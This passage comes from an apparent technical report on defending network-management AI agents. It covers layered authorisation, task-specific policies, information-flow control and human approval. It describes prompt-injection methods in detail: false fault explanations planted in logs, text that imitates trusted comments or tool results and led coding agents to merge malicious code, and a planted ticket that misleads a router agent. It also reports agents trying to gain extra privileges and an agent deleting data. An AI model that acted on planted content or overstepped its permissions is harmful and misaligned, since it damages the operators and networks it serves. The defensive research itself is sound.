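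Security engineers call such a gate a *reference monitor*. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists its three classical requirements: it must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. The gateway fails the first requirement if the agent can also log in to the router directly.

### Microsoft's cloud network

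Malik and colleagues describe one of the few large deployments with published figures. More than 20 specialised agents work on Microsoft's cloud network alongside more than 60 *playbooks*, which are fixed, reviewed sequences of operations.

Each agent request carries a "compound identity" that combines a token from the person who delegated the task, the agent's workload identity, and details of the task, such as the incident that triggered it. The agent can do only what all three allow, which applies the rule that authority may only shrink.

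The authorisation engine first checks that this identity is valid and then applies five layers of permission. Any layer can deny the request.

| Layer | What it limits | Router example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Who may use the system at all | The caller belongs to the right security group |
| Tool | Which services the agent can reach | The router gateway, but not the billing system |
| Function | Which operations it can call | Reading counters, but not changing link costs |
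| Parameter | Which values it can supply | Only routers at northern and southern sites |
| Execution context | When and how widely it can act | Only during an open incident, on at most 10 devices |

Tools outside an agent's list do not appear in the model's input, and each agent has a quota of calls for each tool. Malik and colleagues still found that agents regularly tried to use tools they did not have, because the models hallucinated capabilities, and concluded that denying everything by default is essential.

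The team that runs a tool writes that tool's access policy. It keeps the policy as a text file in Git, a system that records every change. A reviewer must approve each edit, and an approved edit takes effect in less than 30 seconds. The central platform team sets some limits that tool teams cannot override.

Agents may read from network devices through a proxy but may not write to them. To make a change, an agent uses a playbook, which can hold limited write permission because engineers have reviewed and tested its steps. Temporary permission for configuration changes lasts at most eight hours, and agents can use it only through playbooks. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and an agent cannot start the approval process.

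### One policy, two calls

Malik and colleagues publish a sample policy for a service that describes the network's layout. A simplified version for the router gateway could look like this:

```yaml
tool: RouterGateway
owner: backbone-team
roles:
  Link-Reader:
    functions: [ListLinks, ReadCounters]
    parameters:
      site: {allow: "^(north|south)-.*$"}
  Link-Writer:
    inherits: Link-Reader
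    functions: [SetLinkCost]
    parameters:
      newCost: {allow: "^(10|1000)$"}
```

The network-operations agent has the role Link-Reader. It calls ReadCounters for router 7 at the site "north-2", and the engine makes six checks:

1. Ana's token and the agent's identity are valid.
2. The agent belongs to a group that may use the platform.
3. Its role gives it access to RouterGateway.
4. The role includes ReadCounters.
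5. "north-2" matches the permitted pattern, which accepts names beginning with "north-" or "south-".
6. The incident that Ana assigned to the agent is open and covers router 7.

The engine allows the call, and the counters show that link A is faulty. The agent then calls SetLinkCost for link A. This request passes the first three checks and fails the fourth, because Link-Reader does not include SetLinkCost. The agent cannot make this change for Ana, even though she could make it herself. The engine gives the agent the specific reason for the denial without revealing the rest of the rules.

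The agent now calls a playbook to move traffic off link A. The playbook has the role Link-Writer, so the policy allows its own call to SetLinkCost, as long as the new cost is 10 or 1,000.

The playbook's steps are fixed, but in this design the agent still chooses the playbook and tells it which link to change. If a planted note has convinced the agent that link B is failing, a carelessly written playbook will run its reviewed steps on the wrong link. The playbook is then a confused deputy, because it uses its write permission to make a mistaken change that the agent could not make directly. A better playbook reads the counters itself, makes no change if the link is healthy, and confirms that the other link can carry the traffic.

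Patterns in policy files can also go wrong. Malik and colleagues' sample policy denies changes to environments whose names match "prod-.*", which catches "prod-eu" but would miss "production-eu". An allow pattern is safer here because it blocks changes to environments with unexpected names. Malik and colleagues concede that patterns cannot express every constraint on meaning. A pattern can limit the new cost to two values, but it cannot establish which link is faulty.

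### What the Microsoft figures support

Malik and colleagues report these results from eight months of use:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised writes | 0 |
| Detected attempts to gain extra privileges | 47, all blocked |
| Mean time for one authorisation check | 3.2 milliseconds |
| Legitimate operations wrongly denied | 0.3% |
| Median time to change a policy | 5.3 days before tool teams took over, 0.8 days after |
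| Policy conflicts per month | 8.2 before, 1.4 after |

The speed figures are the most useful. At 3.2 milliseconds per check, an investigation with 40 tool calls would take about an eighth of a second longer, so delay is a poor reason for checking only once per session. The gain in policy changes is large, but it comes from comparing earlier months with later ones, so some of it may reflect growing experience with the system.

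The security figures are weaker evidence. The authors work for Microsoft and built the system they assess. The 47 attempts are only those the system detected, so any attempt that got past both the checks and the monitoring would be missing. Even if the count were complete and the attempts were independent, 47 failed attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

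There were no unauthorised writes to devices, largely because the design forbids agents to write to them. This result shows that the prohibition held, but not that the system can distinguish harmful device changes from safe ones. A harmful change that an agent requested through an authorised playbook would not count as an unauthorised write. There was also no comparison group of agents working without the five layers, so the figures don't measure how many bad writes the layers prevented.

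The paper is inconsistent about whether agents have write access. One table lists them as read-only, but the full access matrix lets them write to telemetry systems and to corporate and development tools, subject to each tool's policy. This access could matter if a development tool held scripts or settings that other software later installed on routers.

The activity totals are also hard to reconcile. The abstract refers to "thousands of operations daily" for agents and playbooks together, while the results give 450 agent operations a day, along with 3,558 agent messages and 1,474 playbook runs over a "measurement period" of unstated length. If that period was the full eight months, playbooks ran about six times a day, and each run would have needed roughly 250 operations to bring the daily total to 2,000. A period of about one month fits better, because it would mean around four operations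 per message and 30 per playbook run. But the paper also says that agents resolved more than 1,400 tasks during the eight months, which suggests the longer period. Without a clear total, readers cannot calculate a rate from the 47 attempts.

A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), describes an "Execution Agent" that obtains locks and authorisation for devices, applies fixes and adapts when a step partly fails. The system resolved more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human involvement. This design is compatible with a ban on device writes if the agent acts only by starting playbooks, but adapting to partial failures sounds less like a fixed sequence. According to the paper, the system also continually updates playbooks from agents' results and human feedback. The playbooks deserve their extra trust only if people review those updates before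 they take effect.

Malik and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The person who delegates a task must have an active session, which is a problem when packet loss starts at 02:14 and nobody is logged in. Each policy covers one agent, so the design does not fully handle cases where one agent acts on another's output. The teams responsible for tools also need enough security knowledge to write good rules.

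### Policies written for one task

Microsoft's teams can write rules in advance because each agent has a defined job. A general assistant may pay a bill in one task and summarise an inbox in the next, so a fixed policy that permits payments would also permit them during the summary, when they could be abused. Researchers have therefore tried having a language model write a new policy for each task and ordinary software enforce it.

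Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, developed a leading example. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values. Software checks every call against these rules and blocks anything they do not allow. After the agent learns something new, the model can propose a revised policy. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies the revision *P*′ automatically only if

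*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver, a program that can prove statements about formal rules, checks that each revision allows nothing the old policy forbade. Any revision that fails this test is an expansion and needs approval. In the experiments, only 6% of revisions were expansions.

Suppose the router agent's first policy lets it read counters and change costs on any link between the two sites. After the diagnosis, the model proposes limiting changes to link A, and Progent accepts this automatically. If a planted note misled the model, it might limit changes to link B instead. Progent would accept that too, because the agent gains no new permission, but the agent could then change the wrong link. If the first policy had allowed only reading, any permission to change a link would count as an expansion and require approval.

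Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the data. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another test set, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's test blocked nothing. The first policy, without later revisions, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, it fell to zero.

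Other researchers who ran Progent on AgentDojo found a higher cost in usefulness:

| Test | Attack success, without and with Progent | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-4o | 45.6% → about 5% | about 81% → 68.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma 4, banking only | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |

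*SecureClaw* (2026) reports similar results for Progent, with 3.8% attack success and 60.8% of ordinary tasks completed. All three reruns come from researchers promoting rival systems, who had more reason to get the best out of their own. But their results agree, and Narisetty and colleagues, who had no rival system in their comparison, also found attack success well above 1%. In their tests with a small model, Progent reduced it from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, though they caution that they tried only one attack template on a weak model.

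Progent's policies often fail because the user's request does not contain the necessary information. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The user does not name the recipient's account, so a policy based on the request cannot restrict payment to that account and may allow a payment to an attacker's. NOMOS instead uses a fixed rule, taken from the bank's written policy, that money may go only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. This rule stops the attack but also blocks the genuine payment.

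Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, let a policy refer to what the agent has already done and learned. For the router, such a policy could be:

`read_counters@c . set_link_cost(link=PREDICATE(has_errors))`

The agent must read the counters first, and the system saves the result as *c*. The agent may then change the cost of a link only if a short function called "has_errors" finds errors for that link in *c*. A note about link B could still mislead the agent, but the policy would block the command because link B's counters show no errors. The model that writes the policy receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, not the note.

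Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the policy left any route to the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, and a simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83–87%. On the full Toolathlon set, which has longer tasks, Sapien ruled out 64.6% and the list 32.4%. These scores cannot be compared directly with Progent's, which also count an attack as stopped when the model itself ignored it.

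With Sapien, agents completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model. Some tasks failed because the policy required exact wording, such as "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because writing the policy took the model time. Most of the attacks still possible depended on the content of a message or file, which simple rules cannot assess.

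*PACE* (2026) also reports a lower attack success rate and more completed tasks than Progent on three models. An automated search for new attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it. With only 30 cases, the true success rate with PACE could still be as high as 11%.

Rules that a model writes need checking too. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn written policies into rules, their software had to repair or reject 36.7% of the airline rules and 13.2% of the retail rules because they could not work as written. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the tools needed to authenticate the user.

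The router agent has a narrow job, so engineers can write and test most of its rules in advance. A generated policy could then tighten those rules for each incident, since a mistake in it could block useful work but could not allow anything the engineers had forbidden.

### When permitted actions combine into harm

An agent can cause harm through a series of calls even if the policy rightly permits each one. The router agent may need to read device configurations and to post updates to an outside supplier's ticketing system. If it does both, it can send the supplier a detailed map of the network.

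Attackers can split an attack into steps that each appear harmless. In research cited by *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), each step scored less than 2% for harmfulness, but the complete sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models. The strongest defence tested reduced the success rate by only 28.8%. *ToolGuardian* (2026) concludes from its tests that accurate descriptions of individual tools are not enough, and that enforcement must also consider the task and how actions combine.

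AgentCap lets operators forbid an agent from holding certain permissions together, and its software checks every pair before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, six of the 28 pairs were forbidden, and the software confirmed that none of the others combined access to sensitive data with a way to send it out. It also found that the agent could never use its permission to delete a customer, because one rule required a second permission that another rule prohibited.

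These checks apply within one session, so an agent could save a configuration to its long-term memory and post it from a later session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave that case to future work. The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that two agents can pass data to each other to do something neither could do alone. An operator can mark an agent as "tainted" once it has read sensitive data and block its access to outside services until someone clears the mark. To stop two agents from cooperating this way, the operator also has to mark the agent that receives the data.

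Changes that are safe individually can also cause an outage together, even when no attacker or sensitive data is involved. Suppose two sites are connected by links A and B. One agent asks to move traffic off link A while another, working on a different fault, asks to take link B out of service. Each request is safe on its own because the other link is still working, but together they disconnect the sites. Malik describes a system that checks spare capacity and other operations in progress before each fix. This check works only if the system records the first change as pending before it evaluates the second. Otherwise, two requests that arrive at the same moment can both pass.

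## Stopping hostile data from steering an authorised agent

Suppose the operator lets the network-operations agent change link costs during an open incident. While tracing the packet loss for Ana, the agent reads a ticket filed through the support website, in which a customer has written that engineers traced the loss to link B. The faulty link is actually link A, but the agent believes the ticket and asks the gateway to raise the cost of link B to 1,000. The gateway confirms that the agent is genuine, Ana's delegation is valid, the incident is open and the value is permitted. It then passes the command on, and all the traffic moves to link A.

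Authentication and authorisation both worked, but neither checks whether the agent had a good reason for its choice. Limiting the agent to Ana's permissions stops a confused deputy, but it does not help here because Ana is allowed to change link B.

Instructions and data reach the model in the same text, so it has to infer from wording and layout which parts to follow and which to believe. Early prompt injections mostly planted instructions, but the customer's ticket contains only false evidence, which models are worse at resisting.

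### False explanations in telemetry

Outsiders can often write to a company's logs without breaking in. When a web server rejects a request, it may copy part of it into an error message in the logs. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues used this to attack agents that diagnose faults from *telemetry*, the logs, measurements and request records that a system produces about itself.

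Their software first maps the target's public website. It then sends faulty requests containing a plausible but false cause for the resulting errors and a remedy that would weaken the system, such as installing an old program version with a known flaw. The errors set off an alert that starts the agent, which then finds the false cause and the remedy in the logs.

The researchers tested three simulated applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent proposed the attacker's remedy in 90% of the 180 trials. An AI model judged the results, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 they checked by hand. When they planted ordinary injected instructions instead of false explanations, none succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious about half the time. The false explanations probably worked better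 because they fitted the agent's task. Agents also added true details, such as the server's exact software version, which could make the false diagnosis more convincing to an engineer.

The two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, date from 2024 and 2025, so 90% is a poor estimate for current agents. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on 32 hostile log entries and similar records, five times each. The models issued the planted command word for word in between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials. Telling them to investigate without making repairs cut Llama's rate to 30% and the others' rates to below 2%.

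Recognising an attack did not always keep a model safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72% of trials, yet in 19% it issued some other command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. It issued no such commands when the logs were harmless, which suggests that the hostile text still influenced it. Shah did not validate the patterns the software used to classify commands, so the 19% figure is approximate.

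Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends a unique marker through every public entry point and searches the telemetry for it to find the fields that outsiders can write to. While the agent runs, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral names such as "User#12". The same content always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors.

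AIOpsShield stopped every attack when the researchers repeated their tests. In 36 runs on ordinary faults, the agent succeeded 17 times with it and 18 times without it. Those runs covered only two kinds of fault, so they only weakly support the claim that diagnosis rarely needs text from users. The defence also fails if the defender misses an entry point. It suits the router agent's device logs, where customers' text sits in known fields, but not a support ticket, which is almost entirely free text.

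### What has changed since AgentDojo

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used AgentDojo to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025 and described the work in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. New attacks written for that model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. In another test, with five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

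Newer models resist AgentDojo's original attacks almost completely. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.2% of 935 such attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, without added defences. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack under its default instructions, partly because it often put off payments when the user had left out details.

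Testing an agent against a fixed set of attacks therefore reveals little about what a determined attacker could do. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, although success rates differed sharply. In November 2026, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reported that instructions planted in logs did not cause Gemini 4 to wrongly close any of seven security cases. This is a small sample, and the paper calls fixed strings of this kind a weak test.

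Open-ended requests, such as "Stop the packet loss", are especially risky. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks, 66.7% of attacks on banking tasks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash when the user had left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% when the user had specified everything. An agent cannot ignore all instructions in its data, because a supplier's notice may contain the correct repair steps. For this reason, AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, includes helpful third-party instructions.

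Choi and colleagues tried another attack on GPT-5.2, in which the planted text imitates trusted data. For example, a customer could write a single ticket comment that appears to end halfway through and continues with what looks like a second comment from Ana. Ordinary software would read it all as one comment, but a model infers the structure partly from its appearance and may treat the imitation as real even when the punctuation is wrong. These attacks succeeded in 49.1% of 108 tests.

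An attacker can imitate a tool's output in the same way. Choi and colleagues hid text in the description of a proposed software change. The text looked like a call to the tool that fetches the new code, followed by a result showing harmless code. Three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, assumed the code had already been fetched, reviewed the harmless version and moved to merge the real, malicious one. A ticket for the router agent could contain a fake reading of link B's error counters.

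### Labelling data by its source

*Information-flow control* does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. Software outside the model tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what it may influence. For the router agent, this takes three steps:

1. **Label the inputs.** The software marks Ana's request and the readings from the routers' counters as trusted (T). It marks tickets and free text in logs as untrusted (U).
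2. **Carry the labels forward.** Anything computed from two inputs, *x* and *y*, gets the more restrictive of their labels. In symbols, *ℓ*(*z*) = *ℓ*(*x*) ⊔ *ℓ*(*y*), where T ⊔ U = U.
3. **Check sensitive actions.** Before a call that changes a link's cost, the software checks the labels on the decision to make the call, on the link and on the new cost. It refuses the call unless all three are trusted.

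The software refuses the change if the agent takes "link B" from the ticket, because that value is untrusted, but the change can go ahead if the agent takes "link A" from the counters. The software also refuses a change based on fake counter readings in a ticket, however convincing, because they keep the ticket's untrusted label.

Labels can also protect secrets by listing who may read each piece of data. If Ana, Ben and a contractor may read one file, and only Ana and Ben may read another, then only Ana and Ben may read a summary of both. Such labels can stop an agent from sending router configurations to an outside supplier.

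The software cannot determine which part of a model's input influenced its answer. If the input contains both the counters and the ticket, the software has to mark everything the model then produces as untrusted. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with these checks and 98.8% without them. Practical designs therefore try to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

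### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the agent plan before it reads any untrusted data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools or send instructions to the first. The interpreter records the source and permitted readers of every value, and checks this information against a policy before each tool call.

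For the router, the plan might be:

```python
counters = read_counters(["A", "B"])
faulty = link_with_most_errors(counters)
set_link_cost(faulty, 1000)
```

The customer's ticket cannot add a step to this plan or affect the value of "faulty". If the planning model had instead written a line that used the second model to extract the faulty link from the ticket, the second model might return "B". But the interpreter would record that this value came from the ticket, so the policy could block the change.

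Untrusted data can also influence an action without supplying any of its values:

```python
if ticket_blames_B:
    set_link_cost("B", 1000)
```

Here "B" looks trusted because it comes from the plan, but the ticket determines whether the call happens. CaMeL's strict mode catches this by treating everything inside the "if" block as dependent on the ticket.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot rewrite the plan and that no tool call violates the policy. These guarantees assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, that the labels and policy are correct, and that the interpreter has no bugs. Choi and colleagues found a bug in the published code that removed the untrusted label when the second model extracted a value. In normal mode, 23.1% of the disguised-data attacks succeeded, barely fewer than the 25.0% with no policy. Strict mode stopped them all. *Operationalizing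 CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python, such as errors that change the order of steps, make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

Planning first is awkward for diagnosis because each reading usually determines what to examine next. The plan can include branches for expected faults, but the model cannot revise it after an unexpected reading.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent choose its steps one at a time. When a tool returns both trusted and untrusted data, the planning model receives the trusted fields and only a placeholder, such as "ticket_text_1", for each untrusted one. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without seeing the contents, or have an isolated model answer a question about them. It can also open the placeholder and read the text, but the software then marks the whole conversation as untrusted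 and blocks consequential actions from then on.

The order of steps therefore matters. The router agent can read the counters, raise the cost of link A, and then open the ticket to write a summary for Ana. If it opens the ticket first, the software will refuse the change even if the agent has identified the right link.

FIDES can soften this rule by limiting the form of an answer. A yes-or-no answer from the isolated model carries only one bit, too little to contain an injected instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it. That is reasonable for checking, say, whether an email asks for a meeting. It would be dangerous for the router, because one bit is enough to choose between link A and link B.

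With suitable labels and policies, FIDES guarantees that the agent takes no consequential action based on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues also prove that secret data cannot flow directly to anywhere an attacker can read it. The proof does not cover what an attacker could infer from which tools the agent calls or when. FIDES relies on the same assumptions about the user, planning model and tools as CaMeL. It does not guarantee that answers are correct, so a hostile email could still make the isolated model return an empty summary.

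In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policy checks and never with them. These totals exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had wrongly counted as successful attacks. The protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | FIDES with policy checks |
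|---|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the loss with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, completing 68% of the travel tasks because o1 made better use of the placeholders.

### How much useful work the rules block

The newer tests by Choi and colleagues, all with GPT-5.2, show a similar trade-off. Progent, which enforces a policy written for each task, falls between the extremes. A simpler measure also falls between them. It adds random characters to data field names so that an attacker cannot imitate them exactly.

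| Added defence | Disguised-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Random field names add little overhead but cannot stop an attacker from adding a false entry to a list that the agent counts or totals. Strict CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

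Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. An agent without it often needs a person's approval before every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs approval only when an action would break the policy. They modified FIDES to give the planning model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. This reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and increased the tasks completed without any approval by up to 9%.

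Their agent can also ask a person to *endorse* a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving each job. The experiments involved no attacks and assumed that a person would approve every action in a successful run, so they don't show whether people would notice hostile data. If Ana endorsed the customer's ticket without spotting the false claim, the labels would no longer stop the agent from changing link B.

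Hiding data can also leave an agent with too little information to act on. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen, the planning model could see nothing of its surroundings. The researchers had to let it see the answers to yes-or-no questions, and they capped the number of steps because enough answers would reveal everything the system was hiding.

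The router agent faces the same problem, since it cannot diagnose much without reading logs. One option is to let the agent read every log and ticket and name a suspect link, but allow only a playbook that checks the counters itself to reroute traffic. A false ticket could then waste the agent's time but could not move traffic off a healthy link.

This arrangement works only when trusted measurements reveal the fault. Customers may report that one application is slow while every counter looks normal. The only evidence is then untrusted text, so a strict rule would block the repair until a person had investigated. Trusted measurements can also mislead, because a label records where data came from, not whether it is true. Pasquini and colleagues, for example, raised genuine error counts by sending bad requests.

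### Training, filters and architecture

Developers can instead train models to resist hostile text. This needs no labels or policies, and it seems largely responsible for the fall in attack success rates on AgentDojo. A well-trained model may also reject a false claim when writing a report. Information-flow control offers little protection in that case because the report changes nothing on the network.

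The weakness of training is that it lowers the rate of successful attacks without setting a limit on them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.2% and 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 86%, and an attacker can easily produce a thousand log entries. The formula probably overstates the danger, because some attacks fail every time. In CAISI's test, if the 25 attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, at least one would almost always have succeeded, but the actual rate was 80%. Even so, a low attack success rate in a test offers limited reassurance when one wrong command can cause an outage.

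Filters, which scan text for signs of an attack before the model reads it, have worked less well. The false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted got past two of three detectors every time and past the third 85% of the time. Microsoft's filter caught one of Shah's 32 hostile records and Google's caught none, although both caught the same text without the surrounding log format. In tests by Choi and colleagues, a filter from Meta caught 34.9% of the ordinary injected instructions and none of the disguised data. Stricter filters can also block useful work. In *AutoDojo*, one such filter cut DeepSeek-v4-Pro's completion of ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, and newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

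Filters are still useful as alarms. The three that Pasquini and colleagues tested never flagged clean data, so an alert from one of them would be worth investigating.

Architectural defences such as CaMeL and FIDES are most justified when an agent has only a few dangerous functions and the operator can say which data should control them. The router agent fits that description, so its operator can require trusted data for every change to a router and rely on the model's training for the rest of the investigation. A personal assistant is a harder case because many of its ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill that arrives by email, require acting on what a stranger has written.

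Neither approach fully protects the person who reads the agent's report. If the false ticket leads the agent to blame link B in its summary, Ana may order the change herself, and the software will treat her order as trusted.

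## Approving a command and running exactly that command

Some decisions are unsafe to leave to an agent even when hostile text is kept away from them. An operator may want a person or a second program to approve each of the riskiest commands before it runs. Approval helps only if the approver notices a bad command and the system runs exactly the command the approver saw.

### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

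ASD's ACSC advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. An operator might sort the router agent's actions like this:

| Action | Worst plausible result | Can the operator undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read error counters | Slight extra load | Nothing to undo | None |
| Change the cost of a minor link | Slow traffic at one site | Usually within seconds | A second agent |
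| Change the cost of a main link | Regional outage | Usually within seconds | One person |
| Erase a router's configuration | Long outage | Only from a backup | Two people |
| Send configurations outside the company | Attackers learn the network's layout | No | Two people |

Whether a command is easy to undo depends on the circumstances. Raising the cost of link A is easy to undo, unless it moves the operator's own connection to router 7 onto a link that fails. In that case, an engineer may have to drive to the site.

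Under the guidance, system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. An agent that misunderstands an action will probably misjudge its risk. The agent at PocketOS, for example, stated afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, so it would probably have rated the deletion as low-risk. A planted note could also mislead an agent by describing a dangerous change as routine. The rules for which actions need approval therefore belong in the gateway's policy, where the agent cannot edit them.

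A list that rates each call separately can still miss harm from a combination of calls. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. The gateway can allow for this by counting recent changes and requiring a person's approval once the count passes a limit.

### Just-in-time access and separate roles

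With just-in-time access, the router agent normally has permission only to read. When an engineer approves a change, the authorisation server issues a credential that can change the cost of link A on router 7 for five minutes. If the agent makes three changes a week, it has write access for at most 15 minutes, or about 0.15% of the week. At any other time, it has no write permission for an injected instruction to misuse. ASD's ACSC recommends such credentials for high-impact actions, but NIST says that just-in-time access is still far from universal, even as zero trust becomes common.

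The benefit largely disappears if the server grants every request automatically, so somebody has to examine the risky ones. Under two-person approval, the person who asks for a change cannot be the only one who approves it. If Ana asks for a change, another engineer, Ben, must also approve it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewers should not benefit from the output they approve. Ben would be a poor choice if his bonus depended on how quickly the team closed incidents.

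Operators can also divide the agent's work among separate roles, such as the Reader, Orchestrator and Actuator that ASD's ACSC suggests. In the router example, the reader collects counters and tickets but cannot change anything. The orchestrator plans the repair and proposes a command. The actuator can send commands to routers but never reads a ticket. Project Navi (2026), a company that builds software-development agents, proposes a similar split between an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner.

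As in any chain of agents, a false ticket that misleads the agent reading it can still mislead the others through that agent's summary. The actuator therefore has to require a valid approval for each command and ignore any assurance from the orchestrator that nothing is wrong.

### How often people approve

NIST warns that agents that ask for approval too often cause *consent fatigue*, in which people click "allow" without thinking to keep the work moving. It compares this to a known attack on logins, in which an attacker sends approval requests to someone's phone until the person gives in and accepts one.

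Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve almost all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97% in August 2026. These figures do not by themselves prove that users are careless, because if one request in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

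A better test is whether people stop the harmful requests. Anthropic hired a research vendor to study 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Two such reviewers working independently would together catch about 25% of dangerous commands (1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.25), but the gain would be smaller if the second relied on the first.

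Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this result, since it was promoting an automatic alternative that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer changing a live router. But these factors less easily explain the fall over the course of a session, because the same conditions applied throughout.

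Users resisted more in an academic experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 40% of those that went beyond the task, compared with 46% for participants with an automatic mode and 67% for those who had written permission rules beforehand. The 67% figure is not directly comparable, because the rules had already settled some cases and those participants saw only the rest. Even so, writing rules beforehand did not protect people better overall. In an initial sample of 94 participants, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions as they came.

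Some people stop reviewing commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effects, and some reports involved both. A short command can run a script that contains almost anything, so a reviewer can judge little from the command alone. Ben would have the same problem if the router agent asked him to approve "change set 4471".

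Asking for approval more often can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. The rates from Anthropic's study illustrate the effect for an agent that proposes ten harmful commands over a long period. If few commands require approval, eight of the ten might go to a reviewer who is still alert and catches 17%, or 1.4 on average. If every command requires approval, all ten go to a tired reviewer who catches 5%, or 0.5 on average.

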